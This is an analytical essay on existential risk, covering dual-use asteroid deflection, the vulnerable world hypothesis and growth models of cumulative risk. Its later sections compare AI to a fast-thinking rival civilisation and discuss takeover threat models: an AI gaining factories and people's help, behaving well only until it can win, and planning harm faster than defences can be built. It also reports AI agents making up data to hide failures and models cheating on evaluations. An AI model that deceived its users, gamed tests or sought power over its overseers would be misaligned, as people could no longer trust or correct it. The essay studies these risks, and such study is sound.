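There is also disagreement about who else would have the technology. The defensive advantage described in the report depends on more than one side having it, because victims can push an asteroid back only if they have their own means of deflection. Sagan and Ostro thought it "wildly unrealistic" to spread the technology among many countries in the hope that they would keep each other in check.

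A version of the report posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Assessing the Risks of Dual-Use SSSB Deflection*, adds that hackers might take over a deflection mission funded by someone else. They would still have trouble aiming, since a spacecraft built to push an asteroid away from Earth may not be able to steer one accurately towards it. Founders Pledge expects the danger to grow if people settle other planets, because a colony on Mars could attack Earth without damaging its own home. Even then, it expects better weapons than asteroids to be available.

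### Easy nukes

Bostrom's *vulnerable world hypothesis* generalises this kind of worry into a claim about technology. As quoted in the physicist Michael Nielsen's *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023), it holds that if technology keeps developing, people will at some point gain abilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely. The exception is a civilisation that has moved far enough away from what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, governments can't reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing terrible things, and countries have no dependable way to solve global problems together. People also have many different motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them too.

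Bostrom's main example is "easy nukes". He asks what would have happened if scientists in the 1930s or 1940s had discovered a simple way to make a nuclear weapon. Nobody could have known beforehand that making one would be hard. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, cost more than $20 billion in today's money. Nielsen points out that the energy of a one-kiloton explosion costs only about $50,000 as electricity.

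One reply is that if a simple process could wreck a planet, it would have occurred naturally by now. Nielsen partly agrees, but argues that chance produces only a tiny fraction of the possible arrangements of matter, whereas somebody who understands the subject can search for the dangerous ones. He imagines a planet with an atmosphere of carbon dioxide and sand made of magnesium grains, each with a thin protective coating. Nobody there has ever seen a fire. Once the inhabitants learn enough chemistry, they find that a little oxygen and a strong spark can set the sand alight, and that burning magnesium releases more oxygen from the carbon dioxide. The fire then spreads wherever there is sand. Nielsen hasn't done the detailed calculations for this planet, so the example only illustrates how knowledge could be the last thing needed to cause a disaster.

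Such examples show that a vulnerable world is conceivable, but not how likely we are to live in one. Nielsen treats the question as open, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that the hypothesis is false. He calls the opposite view the "Friendly World Hypothesis" and says he assumed it for most of his life.

Bostrom proposes much stronger global governance, and policing good enough to catch anyone preparing mass destruction, which might require constant surveillance of everybody. Nielsen is wary of this, given what secret police have done with far less information. Bostrom's milder proposal is *differential technological development*, which means slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. Sagan and Ostro's plan to survey the sky first and build the means of deflection later is an example. Differential development requires technologies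 to arrive in a safer order, whether progress overall is fast or slow.

### Natural and human-made risks

Most published estimates put human-made risks far above natural ones, although the estimates of human-made risk rest on much weaker evidence. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) cites a 2019 study by Andrew Snyder-Beattie and colleagues that estimated the natural risk of human extinction at less than one in 870,000 a year. The study drew on the history of large natural catastrophes and on how long other mammal species typically survive.

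A long survival record is evidence that the yearly risk of extinction has been low. The human genus, *Homo*, has existed for about two million years. If the yearly risk had been one in 870,000 throughout, the chance of lasting that long would have been about 10 per cent, and at any higher risk it would have been lower. But we could only ever find ourselves in a species that had survived, so our own record may make the world look safer than it is. The records of other mammals are a useful check on this bias.

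No such record exists for engineered diseases or nuclear war, so the estimates below are judgements. Trammell and Aschenbrenner set today's human-made risk at 0.1 per cent a year, to match a figure from Nicholas Stern's 2007 review of the economics of climate change. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), puts the chance of a human-made existential catastrophe over the next century at about one in six.

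| Danger | Chance per century | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| An impact that disrupts civilisation (Sagan and Ostro) | About 1 in 5,000 | Craters and counts of asteroids |
| Human extinction from any natural cause (Snyder-Beattie and colleagues) | Less than 1 in 8,700 | Past catastrophes and survival of species |
| Human-made existential catastrophe (Trammell and Aschenbrenner) | About 1 in 10 | Assumed rate of 0.1 per cent a year |
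| Human-made existential catastrophe (Ord) | About 1 in 6 | Personal judgement |

The impact in the top row is more likely than extinction from all natural causes because many people would probably survive it. The estimates for human-made risks would still be above the natural limit if they were divided by a hundred. So for a civilisation like ours, faster progress probably affects safety more by changing human-made dangers than by providing an earlier defence against asteroids.

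### Hurrying through a dangerous period

Faster progress could reduce human-made risk too, if the danger is temporary. Aschenbrenner proposed a model of this in 2020 and later developed it with Trammell. In the simplest version, the yearly risk depends only on how advanced technology is. Civilisation passes through each level of technology once, and spends less time at each if it moves faster. The *cumulative risk* is the sum of the yearly risks, and the chance of survival is e^(−cumulative risk).

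Suppose the dangerous period would last 100 years at the normal speed of progress, with a risk of 0.2 per cent a year, and would be followed by safety:

- Normal speed: 100 years × 0.2% = 0.2, so the chance of survival is e^(−0.2), or 82 per cent.
- Double speed: 50 years × 0.2% = 0.1, so the chance of survival is e^(−0.1), or 90 per cent.

The improvement depends on the yearly risk staying the same. If doubling the speed also doubles the yearly risk, the cumulative risk is 0.2 again and the chance of survival is no better than before. If doubling the speed triples the yearly risk, the chance of survival falls to 74 per cent.

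Whether faster progress raises the yearly risk depends on where the danger comes from. A *state risk*, such as an accident with weapons that already exist, builds up for as long as the situation lasts, so a shorter period is safer. A *transition risk* comes from developing something new. If the dangerous period consists of 100 experiments, each with a 0.2 per cent chance of disaster, the cumulative risk is about 20 per cent however quickly people get through them. Stopping before the last experiment would reduce that risk.

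The simple model also assumes that civilisation will eventually become safer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an economic reason why it might. While people are poor, extra consumption matters a lot to them, so they accept risky technologies. As they get richer, each extra purchase matters less and they have more to lose, so they spend more on safety. The yearly risk may therefore rise and then fall. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after the similar pattern economists have proposed for inequality and pollution.

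In their illustration, risk is proportional to the level of technology multiplied by the square of the share of potential consumption that people keep. If technology doubles and people consume only as much as before, they keep half of what they could have had, and the risk halves. Long-run survival is possible only if an extra pound is worth less than half as much to people after their consumption doubles.

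With fairly standard values, the model gives civilisation about a 65 per cent chance of surviving from today onwards. Jumping ten years ahead overnight would raise that by only about 0.7 percentage points, because it would skip ten years of risk at a little over 0.1 per cent a year. So even on the model's favourable assumptions, a small speed-up improves the chance of survival only slightly.

### When the result reverses

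If the yearly risk of catastrophe never fades, catastrophe is certain however fast civilisation progresses, and faster progress may only bring it forward. Faster progress can also make an avoidable catastrophe certain if it speeds up dangerous technologies but not protective ones. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which protection improves with the square of calendar time, however fast technology develops. If the danger grows as the square root of time, the risks of all future years add up to a finite total and civilisation may survive. If faster technology makes the danger grow as time to the power of 1.5, the total is infinite and civilisation is certain to end.

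People may also fail to buy the safety they want. On the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter on the original paper, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, quotes the researcher Carl Shulman's objection that the model treats safety policy as though the whole world chose it together, weighing consumption against danger. Real countries compete, and each may hope that others will pay for safety. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) likewise mentions that a lack of coordination could stop risk from falling as people grow richer. This is probably the most important weakness, because countries could spend their wealth on an arms race instead of safety.

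Stopping progress isn't safe either if the world is already dangerous. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a disaster that returns the world to its state in 1924. The yearly risk might be lower than today's, but people would have to live through the invention of nuclear weapons again. In a later version of the work, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the risk-minimising rate of technological growth is typically positive and "may easily be high".

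2PM's blog essay *Strategy* (2026) goes further and claims that freezing progress "mathematically guarantees eventual catastrophe". That follows only if the freeze lasts for ever and people do nothing to reduce the danger in the meantime. At a risk of 0.1 per cent a year, a ten-year pause adds about 1 per cent to the cumulative risk. The pause would be worthwhile if people used it to reduce the later risk by more than that.

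Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, applies this reasoning to an AI company that could use some of its computing power for safety research. Most of the numbers come from judgements by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The company's final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as a proposed limit allows, so safety research would have to halve the danger nearly six times. Each halving takes 2.9 months even with all the computing power devoted to it, or about 17 months in total. If the company does the safety research first and then develops at the original pace, the chance of catastrophe is 8 per cent, compared with 75 per cent at full speed without the delay. But nobody has measured how productive safety research is. If it achieved much less than Gan assumes, the same delay would reduce the risk by much less.

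### A century in ten years

In a 2025 Forethought essay, the philosopher Will MacAskill and his colleague Fin Moorhouse imagine what would have happened if all the discoveries and inventions of 1925 to 2025 had come in the ten years after 1925. People would have walked on the Moon in 1929. The first atomic bomb test would have come about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission, and the Second World War would have lasted about seven months.

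MacAskill and Moorhouse worry that human thought and institutions would not keep up with technology. At ten times the pace, the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war, would have lasted 31 hours instead of 13 days. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, wrote that a decision within 24 hours would probably have been very different and "filled with far more risks". MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to a normal century in which everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

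They don't claim that such fast progress would be worse overall, and the growth model shows why that is hard to settle. Suppose a century normally contains ten nuclear crises, each with a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe, and that accidents with existing weapons add another 0.1 per cent a year. The cumulative risk is 0.2, half from the crises and half from the accidents. Now compress the century, with its ten crises, into ten years. The accidents add only 0.01, but if having less time to think doubles the danger of each crisis, the crises add 0.2. The total is then 0.21, slightly higher than before, though a smaller effect on each crisis could have lowered it.

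Critics doubt that the compression will happen. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to cause it, partly because they calculate that AI's total research effort is growing more than 500 times faster than humanity's. This comparison counts improvements in AI's computers and software, but not improvements in human researchers' tools. The growth might also slow, and organisations have often taken decades to make full use of a new technology. These are reasons to think a compressed century is less likely, but they don't show that people would cope with one.

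A fast-thinking civilisation would be in the opposite position to the people in the compressed century. At *k* = 1,000, a 31-hour crisis would last more than three and a half subjective years, while missiles and messengers would travel at their usual speeds. Its leaders would have time to consult widely, check reports and reconsider their decisions. But their opponents would have just as long to plan a surprise attack, and weapons designers would think faster too. Safety depends on how much thought goes into each new danger, so it isn't enough to know only how fast a civilisation thinks or only how fast it progresses.

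### Defences that need agreement

Asteroid defence needs agreement between countries as well as better rockets, because someone has to decide who bears the risk if a deflection falls short. A push too weak to make an asteroid miss Earth may still move the impact site, perhaps from one country to another. A country outside the original danger zone could reasonably object to a deflection attempt that its neighbours regard as their only hope.

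Mistrust can make even a small asteroid dangerous. The one that exploded over Siberia in 1908 flattened about 2,000 square kilometres of forest. Stevenson, in *Paradoxes of Planetary Defence*, suggests that the same asteroid might have set off a nuclear war if it had struck the same place fifty years later. By then, countries had bombers and missiles ready to respond to what looked like an attack. A shared warning system would reduce that danger and cost much less than deflecting the asteroid.

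Some writers want countries to control deflection jointly. According to Stevenson, the political scientist Daniel Deudney proposes that only a consortium of the world's leading states should track and divert asteroids, but doesn't make clear who would belong to it. Founders Pledge suggests that countries could share the exact paths along which they plan to move asteroids. Sagan and Ostro doubted that any international control could be reliable enough for such a dangerous technology.

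History gives some grounds for hope. In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (2024), Nielsen observes that violence between people has fallen over the past four centuries, even as technology has made individuals more powerful. A common explanation is that people have become better at cooperating and have built better institutions. But Nielsen also quotes the mathematician John von Neumann, who asked in 1955 whether people could make the necessary adjustments fast enough. Because this improvement took four centuries, it doesn't show that institutions could adapt if the same changes happened in forty years.

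Governments can do some of this work before anyone finds a dangerous asteroid. They could agree on how likely an impact must be before they start building spacecraft, who would pay, and who would check the asteroid's new path. Such an agreement might take years to reach, and negotiations are likely to be easier while nobody knows which countries will be in danger.

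## Where the comparison with AI holds and where it fails

Countries negotiating over an asteroid would at least agree on what it was. But people who use asteroids and fast civilisations in arguments about AI can mean three quite different things, and evidence for one may count against another.

### Protector, rival or rock

In the *protector* comparison, AI is a fast-thinking civilisation on our side that deals with dangers we couldn't handle alone. For this to work, the AI has to be faster or better than people at the thinking the danger requires. It also has to have enough machinery to carry out its plan before the deadline, and do what we want.

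In the *rival* comparison, the fast civilisation is our opponent. Yudkowsky asked readers of *Time* in 2023 to picture "an entire alien civilization" that thinks millions of times faster than people and starts out confined to computers. Amodei's "country of geniuses in a datacenter" thinks only about ten times faster than we do. An AI can threaten us in this way only if its aims, or those of whoever controls it, conflict with ours. It must also gain enough physical power and use it before people can stop it.

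In the *asteroid* comparison, AI is the approaching threat, and how fast it thinks hardly matters. The comparison holds if there is a serious chance of catastrophe and people could prevent it by acting together in time but aren't doing so.

If factories and laboratories turned out to hold AI back severely, people hoping for a protector would be disappointed, while those afraid of a rival would be relieved. People who think of AI as an asteroid might also welcome the delay, because it would give them more time to prepare.

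### Clock ticks and thoughts

Claims that AI will think millions of times faster than people usually start by comparing hardware speeds. A processor's clock ticks about a billion times a second, while brain cells typically fire one to a hundred times, so the ratio is at least ten million. The AI researcher Ege Erdil (2024) argues in *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* that this ratio is misleading because nothing useful happens in one tick.

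A language model writes one *token*, a word or part of a word, at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it. Erdil estimates how long a token takes on the A100, a widely used AI chip:

1. The chip needs about 4.5 microseconds to multiply any two grids of numbers, and about 100 microseconds to do it efficiently. That is more than 100,000 ticks.
2. A large model has about 100 layers, each with at least two of these multiplications, and they have to happen one after another.
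3. The 200 multiplications take 20 milliseconds, so the model writes about 50 tokens a second.

Fifty tokens is about 20 words, and a person typing quickly manages about one word a second. On this measure *k* is about 20 instead of ten million. The same chip can serve many users during those 20 milliseconds, but their tokens belong to separate trains of thought. The estimate is still about right for ordinary services. *Realtime-Bench* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests in which the world keeps changing while the AI thinks, treats 64 tokens a second as broadly realistic.

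Erdil adds that the brain isn't slow if we count all its calculations together. One common estimate is that it does 10¹⁵ calculations a second, enough to run a large language model at 1,000 to 10,000 tokens a second.

A commenter on the essay pointed out that one firing of a brain cell isn't a thought, just as one clock tick isn't. This is fair, but it means that neither number measures thinking, so the ratio between them still doesn't compare thinking speeds.

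An engineer who works on AI chips argued that special hardware could still make an AI a million times faster than a brain. Today's chips share a few hundred thousand multiplying circuits among all of a network's connections. If every connection had its own circuit, a network with 175 billion connections would need about 310,000 times as many circuits as an H100 chip has. Erdil replied that a chip with 10¹⁵ such circuits would cover about two square kilometres. Light takes more than three microseconds to cross a kilometre, so a single clock for the whole chip could tick only about 300,000 times a second, which is 300 times the speed the engineer assumed for the brain. In response, the engineer proposed dividing the work among thousands of smaller chips linked by light.

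Even the engineer doubted that anyone would build this machine, because slower chips that share their circuits are more profitable. The engineer also expected the physical world to limit research at much lower speeds.

Another commenter noted that a processor gives off about 1,000 watts per cubic centimetre and a brain about a hundredth of a watt. A chip that did the brain's calculations could therefore use far more power for its size and probably run much faster. This is a good reason to expect fast AI eventually, provided somebody works out which of the brain's calculations matter.

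One commenter gives a more modest reply, which is stronger. They expect future AI to do everything a company founder does, but 10 to 100 times faster, except when it has to wait for other people. Erdil would probably accept a speed-up of that size, but would attribute it to better software or more computing power rather than to clock speed.

Speed also depends on the task, so we can compare two minds for speed only on work that both can do. A calculator does arithmetic far faster than a language model, but that doesn't make it a faster thinker. Erdil writes that in 1997, chess programs on ordinary computers could match the best humans only if they had orders of magnitude more time for each move.

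### From words to finished work

METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, publishes the best-known measure of the work AI can do. A model's *time horizon* is the length of task that it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports time horizons of up to 27 hours for public models, compared with about an hour in March 2025. The time horizon does not measure speed, because a model might take one hour or fifty to complete a task that takes a person 27.

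METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives only a rough comparison of calendar speed, with AI agents typically "several times faster than humans" on tasks they complete successfully. The agents take fewer steps, look up fewer things and often write a program in one go. METR doesn't publish exact times because they vary with the company running the model and how the agent is set up. The humans METR timed were new to each project, so the agents' lead over someone who already knew the work would be smaller.

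*How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (Wang, Shao and colleagues, 2025) compared four AI agents with 48 human professionals on 16 tasks such as analysing data, writing and designing a logo. The agents took 88.3 to 96.6 per cent less time, making them roughly 9 to 29 times as fast. But their work was worse, and they sometimes made up data to hide what they couldn't do. Professionals who used AI to automate their work took 17.7 per cent longer, largely because they had to check and correct what it produced. Those who used AI to help with their usual way of working became 24.3 per cent more efficient. These agents are more than a year old, so the results probably understate what AI can do today, though people still have to check its work.

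The gain for people working with newer agents varies a lot. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) analysed 5,305 records of seven staff members using Anthropic's coding agent in January 2026. It estimated that they finished the tasks 1.5 to 13 times faster than they would have without AI. An AI model estimated how long the tasks would otherwise have taken, and the records cover only work that the staff chose to give the agent.

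AI's advantage over people may shrink on harder work. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that in METR's earlier tests, agents often beat people on simple, cheap tasks but fell behind as the tasks got harder and the budgets grew. That may be changing, since Kinniment and colleagues found that models now usually match or beat the skilled humans tested on coding and optimisation tasks.

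The speed-up for a whole field is smaller still. METR estimates that progress on one set of Anthropic's benchmark scores has been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it was before, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). METR thinks AI probably caused much of the acceleration but has no decisive evidence. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that agents now carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. OpenAI still expects overall progress to lag behind such measures, because AI research has many possible bottlenecks.

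METR's testing of AI models is a small example of a practical bottleneck. To measure a new model's time horizon, METR runs it about a thousand times. This should take a day, but the whole process usually takes at least one to two weeks because equipment breaks down and people have to check whether the model cheated.

AI can also be slower than people. Tang and colleagues tested 12 AI models and 27 people on games and web tasks that kept changing while the player thought. In the games, people acted every 0.87 seconds on average, while the models acted every 2.9 to 11.1 seconds. People succeeded 72 per cent of the time and the best model 31.7 per cent. On the web tasks, such as bidding in a live auction, the best model succeeded 52.2 per cent of the time and people only 7.3 per cent, perhaps because the models understood unfamiliar instructions much sooner.

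Claude Opus 5 completed 70 per cent of all the tasks when the researchers stopped the clock while it was thinking, and 14 per cent when the clock kept running. Asking models to think harder improved the results of all six tested this way with the clock stopped, but had mixed effects when the clock ran. So for now, the people in Critch's slow-motion video would often move before the AI did.

| What is compared | AI's speed relative to people |
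|---|---|
| Typing out words (Erdil) | About 20 times |
| Office tasks (Wang and colleagues) | 9 to 29 times, with worse results |
| Software tasks the AI completes (METR) | Several times |
| People using coding agents, relative to working without AI (METR) | 1.5 to 13 times |
| One company's benchmark progress, relative to before (EconoTimes) | 1.9 times, perhaps not all due to AI |
| Moves in a fast game (Tang and colleagues) | 0.08 to 0.3 times |

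These figures come from different years and systems, so the table is only a rough guide, but none is close to a thousand, let alone a million.

The argument that AI will be powerful may not need a millionfold speed-up, which is a doubtful figure. In the twelve-year asteroid plan, thinking ten times faster saved four and a half of the five years that faster thinking could save. When a job also involves a lot of building, an AI with a *k* of 10 or 20 would already have most of the advantage that speed can give. It could have a much larger advantage if it ran as millions of copies, or if it thought better than people as well as faster.

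### Borrowed resources

The humans in Yudkowsky's story about the alien message have a whole universe that runs at their speed. One critic of the story points out that an AI has only the "scraps" of computing its developers give it. It also has to do any physical experiments in our world and at our pace. That makes it more like Vinge's prisoner than Yudkowsky's civilisation.

The critic expects people to have more computing power than the AI until it has taken over part of the world, and thinks getting that far is a large part of the difficulty. Erdil's figures show how uncertain the balance of computing power is. If one H100 chip does about as much computing as one brain, matching humanity would take eight billion chips, and running Amodei's 50 million geniuses would take 50 million. But by the same figures, a language model writing 50 tokens a second uses at most about a twentieth of an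 H100, so 50 million copies would need only about 2.5 million chips. Nobody knows which of these two chip counts is closer for 50 million AIs as able as Nobel Prize winners.

People will also have had more practice than the aliens, who had never dealt with a simulated civilisation. Each powerful AI will come after many weaker ones and exist alongside others, so people are more likely to get a warning. In the discussion of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's essay mentioned earlier, one participant thought that having three years of roughly human-level AI before far more capable AI would make a takeover about a third as likely. Others replied that nobody can predict with much confidence what those years would be like, and that it would be unwise to count on them.

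The main reply to the resource objection is that an AI can use the resources people already have, such as factories, laboratories and power stations. Both Amodei and the popular FAQ on superintelligence expect that an AI could get people to act for it, and it might not need to trick them. OpenAI reports that its researchers use coding agents throughout the day and give them increasingly complex work, though people still set the priorities and decide whether to pause or release a system. The resource objection gets weaker whenever a company gives its agents more computers, money or authority.

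However, an AI that relies on other people's industry has to work at their speed. If a plan has 30 steps and each one waits a day for somebody to act, it takes a month however fast the AI thinks. The people involved can also ask questions, refuse, or notice that something is wrong. To avoid depending on them, an AI would need its own machinery, which would take time to build. So an AI may well get physical power, but it would still need time to act, much as asteroid defence does. How much time it would need depends on how much of the economy already runs without people when the AI begins.

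An AI that protected people would get resources more easily than one that competed with them. Governments that wanted an AI to stop an asteroid would openly give it data, factories and launch sites. The AI could also ask for help from everyone who might otherwise oppose it.

### An asteroid that people are building

The physicist Max Tegmark made the best-known comparison between AI and an asteroid in a 2023 essay for *Time*. He asked readers to suppose that half of all astronomers gave an approaching asteroid at least a 10 per cent chance of wiping out humanity. People would presumably make a huge effort to deflect it. He wrote that a survey had found that about half of AI researchers gave AI at least that chance. Yet the response to AI reminded him of the film *Don't Look Up*, in which politicians and the media dismiss warnings about a comet.

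The two 10 per cent figures have different origins. Astronomers calculate the chance of impact from an asteroid's possible paths, so those with the same observations should get similar answers. They can also use craters to estimate how often large asteroids hit, and an asteroid's size and speed to estimate the damage. One commenter on LessWrong points out that we have nothing like this for AI, and don't know even roughly how much computing power would make an AI dangerous.

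More observation also settles whether an asteroid will hit Earth, as it did for 2024 YR4, but people who study AI can look at the same systems for years and still disagree about the risk. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's leaders put the chance of human extinction above 90 per cent unless governments respond aggressively, while other researchers think survival is more likely than not.

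An asteroid also has a fixed arrival date, which AI lacks. Kinniment and colleagues report that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. If that continued, models' time horizons would grow from 27 hours to about 2,000 hours, a full working year, in a little under two years. But no particular time horizon marks the start of the danger, and developers could speed up or slow down.

Tests may teach us less about AI than about asteroids, because an AI might respond to what people do and an asteroid doesn't. Engineers can apply DART's results to a dangerous asteroid if they allow for its size and structure. In the discussion mentioned above, one participant compared building advanced AI to raising a dragon in a city. People can practise on a harmless baby dragon, but what they learn has to work the first time on an adult that could burn the city down. Another replied that new conditions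 don't by themselves make failure likely, since a machine built in America usually works in Australia. Someone who expects the lessons to fail has to say which difference would make them fail. The most worrying difference is that an AI, unlike an asteroid, might behave well only as long as it can't win.

The biggest difference is that people are making the AI. Stopping an asteroid takes a rocket and years of lead time. Developers can prevent the threat from a future AI by not building it, which is physically far easier.

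Stopping AI development may be politically harder than deflecting an asteroid. Nobody profits from an asteroid impact, but many people want AI, partly for the medical and scientific advances it might bring, and each developer may fear that others will go ahead if it stops. In this respect, the film *Don't Look Up* fits AI better than it fits a real asteroid, because the American president calls off a mission to deflect the comet when a technology company wants to mine it.

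Tegmark's comparison holds despite most of these differences because it is about how people respond to a danger, not how the danger works. A probability that is hard to estimate can still be high. If a 1 per cent chance of impact by an asteroid as small as 2024 YR4 deserved a formal warning to the United Nations, a much larger estimated chance of human extinction surely deserves serious attention, even if the estimate is several times too high. Inaction is also harder to excuse with AI than with an asteroid, because people could stop AI.

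The comparison is weaker as evidence that the danger is real. Only about one in six of the researchers invited to the survey replied, and those who were worried may have been more likely to do so. Astronomers also have a long record of predicting where objects will go, but nobody has a similar record for the behaviour of superintelligent machines. Tegmark's readers can fairly conclude that they should pay attention to the possible danger from AI, but they will need other arguments to judge whether it is real.

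### The same brake on harm and help

Kelly aimed his complaint about thinkism at people who expect AI to do too much good too quickly, but it applies equally to people who expect too much harm. Likewise, anyone who thinks an AI could take over the world in a few weeks should expect a friendly AI with the same abilities to do a great deal of good in that time.

Amodei passes this test because he expects AI to speed up medicine greatly and also takes the danger of a takeover seriously. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute passes too. It argues that nobody knows how to give a superintelligence the right aims, but it does not claim that one with the right aims would achieve little.

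One can also consistently expect AI to be slow to help but quick to harm, if harm takes less building and testing than protection. In the table's invented example, the harmful plan is hard to work out but fairly quick to carry out, and both sides start at the same time and think equally fast.

| | Thinking time | Acting time | Total at normal speed | Total at *k* = 20 | Total at *k* = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
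| Harmful plan | 20 years | 1 year | 21 years | 2 years | 1 year and a week |
| Protection against it | 5 years | 5 years | 10 years | 5 years and 3 months | 5 years and 2 days |

At normal speed, the protection is ready 11 years before the harm occurs. At *k* = 20, close to some of the measured speeds, the harm occurs more than three years before the protection is ready. People had been safe because the plan was hard to think of, and faster thinking removed that safety even though the defenders also thought faster.

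If we swap the two acting times, the protection is ready first at every speed. When both sides think fast, the side with less left to build tends to win. An asteroid doesn't think, so faster thinking can't hurt the defenders by speeding it up.

Causing harm probably takes less acting time than helping. Trials of a new medicine take years because it has to work reliably without injuring the people who take it, but an attacker can skip safety trials. People trying to help also usually wait for permission and obey treaties, and an attacker can ignore both. Defenders may have to protect everything, while an attacker can look for one weak point.

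But causing harm is sometimes harder than preventing it. Steering an asteroid into Earth, for example, usually takes a much harder and more accurate push than making one miss. An attacker who has to stay hidden can't test a plan openly or ask the rest of the world for help, and a failed first attempt may alert everybody. The argument that people get only one chance to make a superintelligence safe can therefore also apply to an AI that wants to take over, since it couldn't rehearse its plan in the real world either. The AI might deal with this by choosing a plan that doesn't depend on details it can't predict.

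Taking over is also more work than causing damage. To keep running, an AI would need electricity, chips and repairs, and for now people provide all of them. It would have to keep those people working or build machines to replace them, which could take longer than anything in the table. This dependence on people protects us less against an AI whose goals don't require it to survive, or against people who use AI to do as much damage as they can.

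The answer probably varies from one danger to another, and nobody can settle it for AI as a whole by pointing to factories and laboratories. Each case needs its own estimate of how much thinking, building and testing each side would have to do.

OpenAI hopes that automated research will help to protect important infrastructure, defend against dangerous AI agents and develop new protective measures. It doesn't treat this as a reason to go as fast as possible, and says that the decision to proceed must depend on human control and informed democratic choices. The example in the table suggests another condition. Protection that takes five years to build must be well under way before AI can work out the harmful plan, because even an AI that is entirely on our side can't make up the lost time by thinking.
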